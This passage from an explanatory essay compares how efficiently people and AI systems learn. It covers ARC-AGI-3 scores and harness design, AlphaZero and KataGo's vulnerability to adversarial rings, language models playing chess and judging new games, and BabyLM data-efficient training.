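The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games is based on this rule, and doesn't mean that the average person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists all 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which people finished 145, or 42 per cent. All ten players of one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another, bp35. The selection of games also favoured people somewhat, because the designers dropped or revised games that too few people could solve.

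The scoring depends on the number of actions a player uses and ignores how long the player thinks. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions that a program needed, the program's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

up to a limit of 115 per cent. A program that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Official runs never produce a score that low for a finished level, since the foundation stops a program once it has used five times the median number of human actions. The lowest possible score for finishing is therefore 4 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

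Counting actions makes this a direct test of sample efficiency. A program that tries everything until something works will get a low score even if it finishes. Squaring the ratio lowers the scores of inefficient programs further, so a score of 25 per cent doesn't mean that a program learned at a quarter of the human speed.

The published scores have used two different human baselines. At the launch in March 2026, h was the number of actions used by the second-best player on each level. In April the foundation changed it to the median, because one player's lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. The median covers only the people who completed the level. With an even number of them, the foundation takes the slower of the middle two, so if just two people finished, the slower one sets the baseline.

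### From below 1 per cent to 100

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that frontier AI had scored 0.26 per cent, measured against the second-best human player. The foundation's April report, which uses the median player as the baseline, gives 0.50 per cent for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.10 to 0.40 per cent for three others. These scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation shows to a model only during testing. A program could score about 0.5 per cent by finishing the first level of four of these games at human speed and nothing else.

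The scores then rose very quickly. The table gives them for the semi-private games, relative to the median player's score. The two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes inputs to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

| Model and month in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
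| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the later models, ARC Prize's *Results* lists only the higher figure, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the scores with the standard harness.

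In July, OpenAI worked out why the harness mattered so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol still had its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans or ideas behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised a long record instead of losing the oldest part. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

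A language model's weights don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the rules has to be in its input. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning after each move also deletes much of what the model has learned. A person in the same position would forget why they made each move, and would have to work out the game again from a list of key presses.

Chollet accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he said general-purpose settings were fair if they were available to all users, nobody had developed them for the test, and developers reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now tests models both ways. Its standard harness carries forward whatever notes a model writes in its visible reply, and the alternative uses the memory features the developer supplies to all its customers.

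With those features, the amount of reasoning hardly affected GPT-6 Astra's score, which stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting from none to the maximum. With the standard harness, it scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. The best result with its own memory also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 with the standard harness. The small differences among the higher scores mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

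TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an eightfold increase within two months.

The higher figures are more appropriate for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their earlier moves. Under the standard harness, a model remembers only what it has written down, so it also needs skill in choosing what to record, which people didn't need. The foundation has a reasonable case for keeping the harness, since it treats every developer's model alike and leaves a record that outsiders can read.

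People can build much more than memory into a harness. Early in 2026 a team at Duke University wrote software that let a model search its past observations with code. On one version of a public game that half of the human players had solved, Opus 4.6 scored 0 without the software and 97.1 per cent with it. On bp35, which 12 of 14 people failed to solve, it scored 0 either way. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that results from a specially designed harness don't carry over reliably to other games, and it excludes them from its official scores.

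### Writing down the rules

GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game and used it to note where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms, which the model names by their colour numbers. The foundation describes such notes as compact symbolic world models.

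This looks more like EMPA than DQN. Astra seems to form explicit rules and plan with them, as EMPA does, although nobody built a vocabulary of object types and collisions into it. It presumably developed its notation from the programming, mathematics and descriptions of games in its training data.

Other programs that did well also relied on written rules. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's mechanism as a computer program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games this way, up from 13.3 per cent in the standard harness with the same weights. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which inflates the figure somewhat, and anyone could prepare for the public games. But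 reruns alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase, so the model must already have been able to work out most of these rules.

The method doesn't require a frontier model either. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The model tested its guesses with short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design choices, including reinforcement learning on earlier runs for one of the submissions.

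The notes are weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. A model may write down a rule but choose its move in some other way, just as people often explain a decision after making it. In the most successful runs, Astra also produced reasoning that the foundation couldn't see. One way to test whether the rules guide its play would be to change a rule in its notes and see whether its moves change to match.

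Before the launch, the foundation had expected programs to solve games only after far more exploration than people need. It found instead that the best models tend either to fail or, once they have understood a game, to finish it about as efficiently as a person. This is some evidence against gradual trial and error, which would produce many slow successes. However, the rule that stops runs at five times the median human count removes the slowest successes from the record, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks.

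### Fewer actions than which people?

At maximum effort and with its own memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used 51.7 per cent fewer. This run scored 98.6 per cent overall, while the 99.9 per cent came from a run at a lower setting. Most of the lead over the baseline doesn't show in the scores, because they are capped at 115 per cent for a level and 100 per cent for a game.

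The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish a level, and many never reached the later ones, so on those levels Astra was compared with the more successful players. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. That figure isn't exactly comparable with Astra's 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games, which the foundation has described both as easier and as harder than the public ones. But the difference is too large for the choice of games to explain easily. In these games, the best models now learn from less experience than most people do.

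The human players may have been able to use fewer actions. They earned $5 for each game they solved and had 90 minutes in total, so it made sense to try things quickly rather than think at length before each move. Astra could think for as long as it needed without affecting its score, and it could write out many possible moves before choosing one. A fairer human baseline might come from players with unlimited time and a bonus for using few actions. They would probably do better, though they could hardly halve the number of actions on levels that require a fixed series of moves.

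But the people had the advantage of seeing a coloured picture, in which a moving block stands out at once, while the models received the grid as text. Dubey's results suggest that a person who had to find objects in 4,096 numbers would need far more than 7 minutes.

Astra's best run cost $342 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus. If people solve 42 per cent of the games they attempt, that comes to about $35 for each game solved, a tenth of Astra's price. The foundation also calculates that the electricity for a person's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing this with a model's price is misleading, because that price also covers chips and buildings. Cost is also a separate question from sample efficiency. Astra needed fewer actions than people partly because it could use so much computation on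 each one.

### What the models knew beforehand

The scores count only what a learner experiences inside the game. The people who played Dubey's games and the foundation's games brought decades of experience to them. A frontier model brings its pretraining, which includes descriptions of thousands of games and the code for many of them. The foundation removed pictures and words from its games, but nobody can remove a learner's general ideas, such as that a small shape in a maze may be the player, that coloured blocks may match up, or that a shrinking bar may be counting down. Because Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior experience into account, a fast learner with enormous pretraining could still rate as less intelligent than a person.

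Models may have practised on similar games. The semi-private set protects against memorised answers, and the foundation requires developers not to keep its data, but a developer could still generate large numbers of imitation games and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests of coloured grids. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the right names for the colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of the test.

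Outsiders can't check how much practice of this kind GPT-6 Astra had. If it had a lot, its score would be the same kind of result as that of Lake and Baroni's network, which learned new rules in their invented language from its input after long practice with similar ones. There are some signs of a more general ability. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data presumably included plenty about the original.

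The results for EfficientZero V2 and Astra are strong evidence that networks can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. But no network in these results matched a person's learning speed after only as much earlier experience as a person has.

The games are also simpler than most of what people learn. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who presses a button once and sees nothing happen can rule it out for that situation. If a working button failed half the time, it would still fail four times in a row one time in 16, so the player would need many more actions to be equally sure. The games also have a fixed goal, a handful of controls and a clear signal when a level ends. The foundation says they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result doesn't prove general intelligence. It plans to release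 a fourth test in early 2027, which Faisal reports will require new ideas as well as discovering rules that somebody else has written.

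## Games with stated rules: chess, Go and newly invented board games

In games like chess and Go, players know the rules before they start. If they do badly, it is easier than in a game with hidden rules to tell whether they misunderstood the game or understood it and played poorly. Changing a rule tests whether they can adapt. Most adults can follow the rules of a new board game within minutes, play it passably soon afterwards and adapt if a rule changes. Machines have tended to do some of these things far better than people and others far worse.

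### Legal play without examples

In 2005 the computer scientist Michael Genesereth and his colleagues at Stanford started a competition in general game playing, for programs that don't know in advance which games they will face. At the start of a match, each program receives the rules in a logical notation called the Game Description Language. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, explain that rules marked "legal" define what a player may do in a position, and rules marked "next" define the position that follows. In noughts and crosses, one rule defines a column as complete when the same symbol fills all three of its squares.

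A program that applies these rules correctly plays legally from its first move, without having seen a single game. To choose between moves, it can use Monte Carlo tree search. In the simplest version, the program tries a move, finishes the game with random moves and records who won. It repeats this thousands of times, each time choosing the move with the highest value of

w/n + c · √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the total number of tries and c is a constant, often about 1.4. A move that has won 60 times out of 100 scores 0.90, and one that has won 5 times out of 10 scores 1.46, so the program tries the second move again because it still knows little about it.

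If somebody changes a rule in the file, the program immediately plays the new version legally, but it may not play well. If each position has 30 legal moves, there are about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten moves of a chess game, and random play is a poor way to judge which are good.

### AlphaZero and a grandmaster's lifetime of games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, also starts with the rules and a tree search, but a neural network replaces the random finish. For any position, the network gives a forecast of the result, v, and a probability p for each move. AlphaZero learns by self-play, meaning that it plays against itself, and runs about 800 steps of search before each move. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

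(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The first part improves the forecasts. The second trains the network to guess immediately which moves the search would favour after 800 steps. Better guesses make the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to imitate.

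AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. A grandmaster who played ten games a day for twenty years, most of them quick games online, would play 73,000. AlphaZero played about 600 times as many. If the grandmaster also studied twenty games a day in books and databases, and these were counted too, the ratio would fall to about 200.

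AlphaZero also ended up far stronger than any grandmaster, so a comparison at equal skill should count only part of its training. It overtook Stockfish, a conventional chess program already much better than any person, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, or roughly 19 million games. That is still about 260 times the grandmaster's 73,000, though AlphaZero must have passed human level some time before.

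Counting games leaves out the search AlphaZero did within each one. If a game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides, 800 search steps per move come to 64,000 steps per game and 2.8 trillion across all its training games. A grandmaster who considered one position every second, for 15 hours a day over twenty years, would reach about 394 million, roughly 7,000 times fewer. But the grandmaster benefits from centuries of other people's discoveries, while AlphaZero started from random moves.

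AlphaZero's skill is also tied to one set of rules. In 2020 DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik used it to explore nine chess variants, including one without castling, and trained it from scratch for each. With the weights from standard chess, AlphaZero's search would still have produced legal moves, but its network would have evaluated positions as if castling were possible. A grandmaster told of the change can see at once that the king will need another way to reach safety.

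MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, doesn't receive the rules. It is given the legal moves in the current position and the result at the end of the game, but it has to look ahead using a world model learned from its own games. It still matched AlphaZero at chess and did slightly better at Go. The same method works for Atari games, and MuZero's descendant EfficientZero V2 learned many of them from two hours of play. Nobody can tell such a program that a rule has changed, so it has to find out by playing.

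### The ring that KataGo misjudged

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, an open-source program trained by self-play, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the second program.

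The second program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

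KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers retrained their attacking program against the December 2023 version of KataGo and won 65 per cent of the games. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training, but the researchers found another variation, with a larger ring, that won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The original attack had won nearly every game, so the added training helped, but it didn't remove the weakness.

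Human players can handle these positions easily, because anyone who knows how captures work can count the empty points around a group of any shape. Large rings probably came up rarely in KataGo's self-play, since strong players seldom build them, and what its network had learned about when a group is safe didn't extend to them. So a program can play at a superhuman level without having learned the general form of an idea that beginners learn in their first lesson.

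People may have such weaknesses too. The psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found in 2008 that expert chess players often missed the quickest win when the position also contained a familiar but slower one. Nobody can make a fixed copy of a grandmaster and play millions of games against it, so we don't know what a comparable search would find in people.

A person who lost to the ring once would probably watch for it in the next game, but KataGo would keep losing the same way with its weights fixed. Even after further training on examples, it could still be beaten by a ring of a somewhat different shape.

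### How language models learned to keep to the rules of chess

Language models learned chess incidentally, from the rulebooks, commentary and game records in their training text. For several years they often played plausible openings followed by illegal moves. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested over 50 models against an opponent that moved at random, and many struggled to finish games or win consistently. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that several generations of GPT models made more illegal moves as positions became less familiar. In the least familiar positions, at least 70 per cent of their moves were illegal.

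A model can also appear to have learned the rules because somebody has supplied the legal moves. In *ChessArena* (2025), a small model with extra chess training made illegal moves 0.2 per cent of the time when it could choose from a list of legal moves, but 30.7 per cent without one. None of the 13 general models that *ChessArena* tested could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, and some lost to random play.

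Some newer models rarely attempt illegal moves in ordinary games. Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, gives a model the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. If the model's move is illegal, the model is told only that the move was illegal. It then gets up to three more attempts before it loses the game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models that were available in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten.

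In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the retries came in the first half of the game, which fits the idea that weaker models rely on memorised openings. But starting from 20 different openings hardly changed the models' ranking, so memorised openings can't account for most of the differences in strength. The stronger models' clean record also comes from positions that arise in normal play, so it doesn't show how they would do in positions as strange as those that defeated the GPT models.

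Playing strength has risen quickly too. OpenAI's o3 won the first Game Arena chess exhibition in August 2025, as Chessdom reported. By November 2026, when Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models at chess, o3 was in 17th place. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first, with a lead of 717 points over o3. On this scale, the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead of an opponent should score on average

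1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

counting a draw as half a point. The formula gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 98 per cent of the points against o3. The ratings compare the models only with one another, and zero is the weakest model's rating, so they can't be read as human chess ratings.

Gemini 4 Carbon wrote an average of 16,255 tokens (about 12,000 words) before each chess move, which would be nearly half a million words over a 40-move game. A human player considers far fewer possibilities, so a model may owe some of its strength to how much it can calculate, even without a search program.

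Chess is also so common in training text that good play doesn't show whether a model can follow rules it has only just read. Świechowski and colleagues tested this by giving four models the formal rules of 35 games and asking them to work out positions and legal moves. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the next position exactly right 95.6 per cent of the time and the position after five moves right 73.4 per cent of the time. It listed all the legal moves correctly 83.9 per cent of the time on average, but only 15 per cent of the time for chess.

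The researchers then disguised the games by changing the names in the rules. When they replaced the names with random strings, the figure for five moves fell to 64.3 per cent. When they used ordinary words with unrelated meanings, such as "chair" and "forest", it fell to 52.3 per cent. A conventional rule interpreter would have been right every time, whatever the names. The model could therefore follow unfamiliar rules to a considerable extent, but the meanings of words could help or mislead it.

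Gemini 2.5 Pro also applied a rule that was missing from the written rules of a farming game, under which a player who buys one commodity loses any other kind they hold. It did this although it could point out the omission when the researchers asked about mistakes. A person might well do the same, since sensible guesses about what a rule means usually help. The model dates from 2025, and later models would probably make fewer mistakes on these tests.

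### Judging a game before playing it

People can often tell from the rules alone whether a game will be fair. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with over 1,000 people and 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. The games were variations on noughts and crosses. In one, seven in a row wins on a ten-by-ten board. In another, the first player can win only with a diagonal line.

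In one experiment, 238 people each judged some of the games, with about 20 people judging each game. They estimated the chance of a draw and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw. The researchers combined these estimates into an expected payoff, which is the first player's chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For example, someone who expects a draw 20 per cent of the time, and expects the first player to win three quarters of the remaining games, predicts a payoff of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

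The researchers explain these judgements with a program called the Intuitive Gamer. For every possible move, it looks one step ahead and scores how far the move would advance its own line and block its opponent's. It then picks a move partly at random, favouring those with high scores. It plays about six simulated games against itself this way to estimate who is likely to win.

The Intuitive Gamer accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's average judgements. That is about as good as possible, since half the participants' judgements accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the other half's. A program that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65 per cent, and one that chose its moves at random accounted for 47 per cent. The Intuitive Gamer examined about 500 times fewer positions than the program that looked five moves ahead.

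Another 302 people played 40 of the new games, plus noughts and crosses, against each other. Over 1,808 games, the Intuitive Gamer typically gave the players' moves about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper program did. It did worse on games in which completing a line loses. Its advantage was also less clear near the end of a game, when people may look further ahead because fewer moves remain.

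This is strong evidence that people can make sensible judgements about a new game after a little imagined play, without any practice. However, every game involved placing pieces on a grid to make lines, so people could draw on years of playing similar games. The researchers also built counting progress towards a line into the Intuitive Gamer, and they leave open what would replace it in chess or Go.

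Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, asked language models the same questions. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also work out or closely estimate the result of perfect play. The table shows how well people, programs and models predicted that result. An answer counts as right if the predicted payoff is within 0.5 of the true one.

| Source of the prediction | Variation accounted for | Right answers |
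|---|---|---|
| Simulated random play | 39% | 57% |
| People | 62% | 69% |
| Intuitive Gamer | 69% | 75% |
| Program looking about five moves ahead | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 31% | 60% |
| o3 | 71% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 88% |

GPT-4's immediate answers were roughly as good as simulated random play. Among the models that reasoned before answering, o3 and GPT-5 did better than people, but DeepSeek R1 did worse. More capable models also resembled people more than GPT-4 did, but only up to a point. o3 matched people at close to the limit of 82 per cent, while GPT-5's answers were closer to perfect play and less like a human beginner's. By changing the instructions, the researchers could make o3 answer more like a perfect player, but they found it harder to make GPT-5 answer like a beginner.

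A model may also reach the same answer as people by reasoning differently. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning, but the researchers could examine that of three other models. When estimating payoffs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out imagined play in 44 per cent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 35 per cent and DeepSeek R1 in 15 per cent. All three compared the game with a familiar one more often, in 77 to 83 per cent of cases. People may make such comparisons too, and neither experiment can show how much these comparisons contribute to their answers.

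Playing new games is a harder test than judging them. *GENSTRAT* (2026) ranked language models on 50 computer-generated card games, then used the results to predict their ranking on ten new ones. Over 440 matches, the correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. For ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. Models that are good at some new card games therefore tend to be good at others, which would be unlikely if their skill came from memorising particular games.

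A model that plays some games well can play others badly. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first of 39 models at chess, draughts and a version of Connect Four in the ratings by Plomecka and colleagues, but last at Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game that many children play. It wrote more than twice as much per turn at Dots and Boxes as any other model, so it may have lost partly because it didn't finish its answers. A person who excels at the first three games is unlikely to come last at the fourth for that reason.

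### When search does the work

A language model can turn a game's rules into code and leave the choice of moves to a search algorithm. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a model uses the rules in ordinary language and some recorded play to write a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes the result of each. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the program to choose moves. The researchers tested this on ten games, four of which they had invented. If the code is correct, the search can start without any training on the game, as *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

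This combination follows new rules and adapts to changed ones much as a general game-playing program does, but people can state the rules in English. It still lacks the knowledge that makes a specialised program strong. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess programs that people built with AI coding agents. The best reached about 2,100 Elo, while the top chess programs exceed 3,500. Two of the agent-built programs beat a solid program written by a person and rated at 1,820. Limited effort may partly explain the gap, since the sessions ended when progress seemed to stall and nobody was aiming for grandmaster strength.

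Because the rules of chess and Go are exact, a computer can play as many practice games as time allows, and a program can learn to win without an understanding that would still apply if the rules changed. The Go program KataGo's defeats revealed more about its understanding than its wins did, because they came from positions that its practice had not covered, where searching further often failed to prevent a loss.

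A good test of learning would give people and programs the same altered version of chess, limit how many positions a program may examine, and count the games each needs to regain its former strength. AlphaZero's training from scratch suggests that a network built for one game would need millions of games. A grandmaster might need a few dozen, though nobody seems to have measured this. The result for a current language model is hard to guess.

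Search can replace understanding only when a program can work out what each move will lead to. A child learning to talk has no stated rules from which to generate a million practice conversations, and has to learn from what people happen to say.

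## Networks trained on what children hear, see and study

Researchers can record what people say around a child and train a network on the recording. If the network starts with random weights and learns what the child learned, the input must have contained enough to learn it from. If it fails, the child may have had something the network lacked. Frank's 2023 article on the data gap proposes several candidates: concepts that children have before they know the words for them, the sights and other sensations that accompany speech, and interaction with other people in conversation. The prior concepts would be part of the learner, but the other candidates are input that a network could in principle receive too.

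A network's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the recordings may have missed most of the child's day, the designers may have chosen poor settings or the test may have been bad. Success shows that one way of learning from the input works, but not that children learn that way.

### Grammar from 10 million words

The largest effort of this kind is BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Teams train language models from scratch on at most 10 million or 100 million words, depending on the division. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) traces these limits to an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At that rate, a child would hear 10 million words in about 1.5 to 5 years and 100 million in about 14 to 50 years, so only the smaller limit is close to early childhood.

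The main test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The network doesn't have to explain anything. The testers add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each word,

log P(sentence) = Σ log p(word | the words before it),

and count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, take about 90 per cent as the human level, which is roughly how well a single adult does. The combined answers of 20 adults score 96 per cent.

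Adults are a reasonable standard because several studies suggest that children handle grammar much as adults do by age five. Bazin and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has heard about 50 million words, whereas the competition's own figures imply 10 to 35 million.

The table gives the BLiMP scores of some of the best networks. A pass is one complete trip through the training text.

| Network | Limit on passes | 10 million words | 100 million words |
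|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | None | 81% | 86% |
| GPT-BERT, next-word version, 2025 | Ten | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| AMLM Hard Decay, 2025 | Ten | 71.4% | – |
| RecursiveGPT, 2026 | Ten | 72.2% | 80.7% |

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports the figures for 2025 and 2026. AMLM Hard Decay ranked first on language tasks in the smaller division in 2025, with the highest average over five tests of the three networks with a limit on passes. RecursiveGPT sends each piece of text through the same block of layers 16 or 24 times, which adds computation but no weights. It scored about one point higher than GPT-BERT's next-word version.

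None of these networks reaches the human level, but the shortfall on this test is modest. GPT-BERT gained 5 points from ten times as much text. If each further tenfold increase added another 5 points, it would reach 90 per cent with about 630 million words, roughly 13 times what a five-year-old has heard. Frontier models learn from more than 100,000 times as many words as people do, so basic grammar can't account for most of that gap. This extrapolation rests on only two scores, though, and the gains may shrink as the scores rise.

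Some points of grammar don't follow the trend. To turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would get "is the boy who smiling can swim?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences of this sort to reject the simpler rule, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children failed to follow the correct rule. In another set of experiments, networks scored barely above chance on forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million.

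Several psychologists and philosophers have claimed that language models refute Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results don't support this claim, because networks trained on only as many words as a child encounters don't learn what the argument is about. They add that the results don't support Chomsky either. A frontier model can form these questions without built-in grammar, but only after training on far more text than a child could take in.

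The networks' knowledge of the world is weaker still. COMPS tests whether a network assigns a higher probability to a sentence like "a robin can fly" than to the same sentence about a whale. Trained on 10 million words, the three networks limited to ten passes through the text scored between 52.8 and 54.2 per cent, where guessing gives 50. With 100 million words, the best of them reached 60.3. A child has seen birds fly and hardly needs to be told that they can. The low scores on this test are therefore more naturally explained by the networks' lack of visual experience than by a flaw in how they learn.

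Bazin and colleagues conclude that much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words, which is true of BLiMP but not of every ability. The LAMBADA test gives a network five guesses at the last word of a passage that makes sense only as a whole. Gülbahar and colleagues' best ordinary networks were correct 13 per cent of the time after training on 10 million words and 50 per cent after 100 million.

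### How many times a child hears a sentence

The number of words in a corpus does not show how many times the network trains on them. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training, and Bazin and colleagues object that a child hears each sentence once. In 2024 the organisers had defended unlimited passes, arguing that people remember what they hear and can keep learning from the memory. Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody had justified this as an account of how children learn grammar.

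The organisers now partly agree. In 2025 they limited entries to the equivalent of ten passes through the training data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that it is not plausible for a child to encounter every sentence hundreds of times. The organisers also wanted to reduce the advantage of well-funded teams, because *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) had reported that entries using more computation scored higher. The table shows that GPT-BERT lost between 7 and 9 points when the limit came in, which suggests how much the extra passes had helped, although some of that loss may be due to testing it as a next-word predictor.

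Those predictors generally do worse on BLiMP than masked networks, which learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. A person listening to a sentence hasn't yet heard the words that come next. Bazin and colleagues also point out that a masked network can't produce sentences, which children learn to do. GPT-BERT trains in both ways. Some of the best scores therefore come from a kind of training that children don't get.

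### What made little difference

Making the training text more like the language children encounter has mostly not helped these networks, although it ought to if they learned as children do. Bazin and colleagues describe an experiment in which one network trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and another on the same amount of Wikipedia, and both got the same BLiMP scores. Another team got better results from a child-oriented mixture than from Wikipedia, but saw no notable drop when the mixture grew and the share of speech to children fell from 40 to 18 per cent.

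The competition's standard corpus is only about 29 per cent conversation with children, and the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles and simplified encyclopedia articles. The rules let entrants replace it, and teams that wanted to win used even less speech to children. It made up about 10 per cent of the 2024 winner's text, and the winner of the smaller division in 2025 used none. Such entries can show that 10 million words of some kind are enough for a given score, but not that the 10 million words a child hears are enough.

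Ordering the text from easy to hard also made little difference. Teams sorted it by sentence length, vocabulary variety and structural complexity without consistent gains, although *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports one success in the first year. Methods that choose the next training material according to the network's progress have had larger effects. Parents may do something similar when they adjust to what a child has just understood, but these methods need measurements of the network that no parent could make of a child.

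Bazin and colleagues see two possible explanations for the small effect of speech to children. Such speech may be no more informative about grammar than adult text, in which case children must learn more from it than networks do. Or children may respond to something that a transcript leaves out, such as whether the speaker is their mother. Either way, they argue, children and these networks compute differently.

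That conclusion may be too strong, because the test could have missed a difference. Many words in BLiMP are rare in talk with toddlers, so a network trained on such talk may get items wrong because it doesn't know the words, even if it has learned the grammar. Researchers built a similar test, Zorro, from common words to avoid this problem. Children may depend less on being spoken to than English-speaking psychologists have assumed. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian lowlands, adults speak very little to young children, who still learn the language.

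BabyLM has also tried to supply the other things on Frank's list. One division let networks train on pictures with captions, and another let them train by interacting with a larger language model that responded to their output or graded it. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry with pictures beat the organisers' baseline, and no interactive entry beat those trained on text alone. Few teams entered either division, and the organisers have since merged both into the main competition.

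These are weak tests of Frank's ideas. A caption is written to describe a photograph, whereas a parent may say "careful, it's hot" while a child reaches for a cup. BabyLM's tests for these divisions also rely heavily on written grammar, which pictures can do little to teach. The results show that adding images to a text network does not easily improve it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether sight helps a child learn.

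### One child's view

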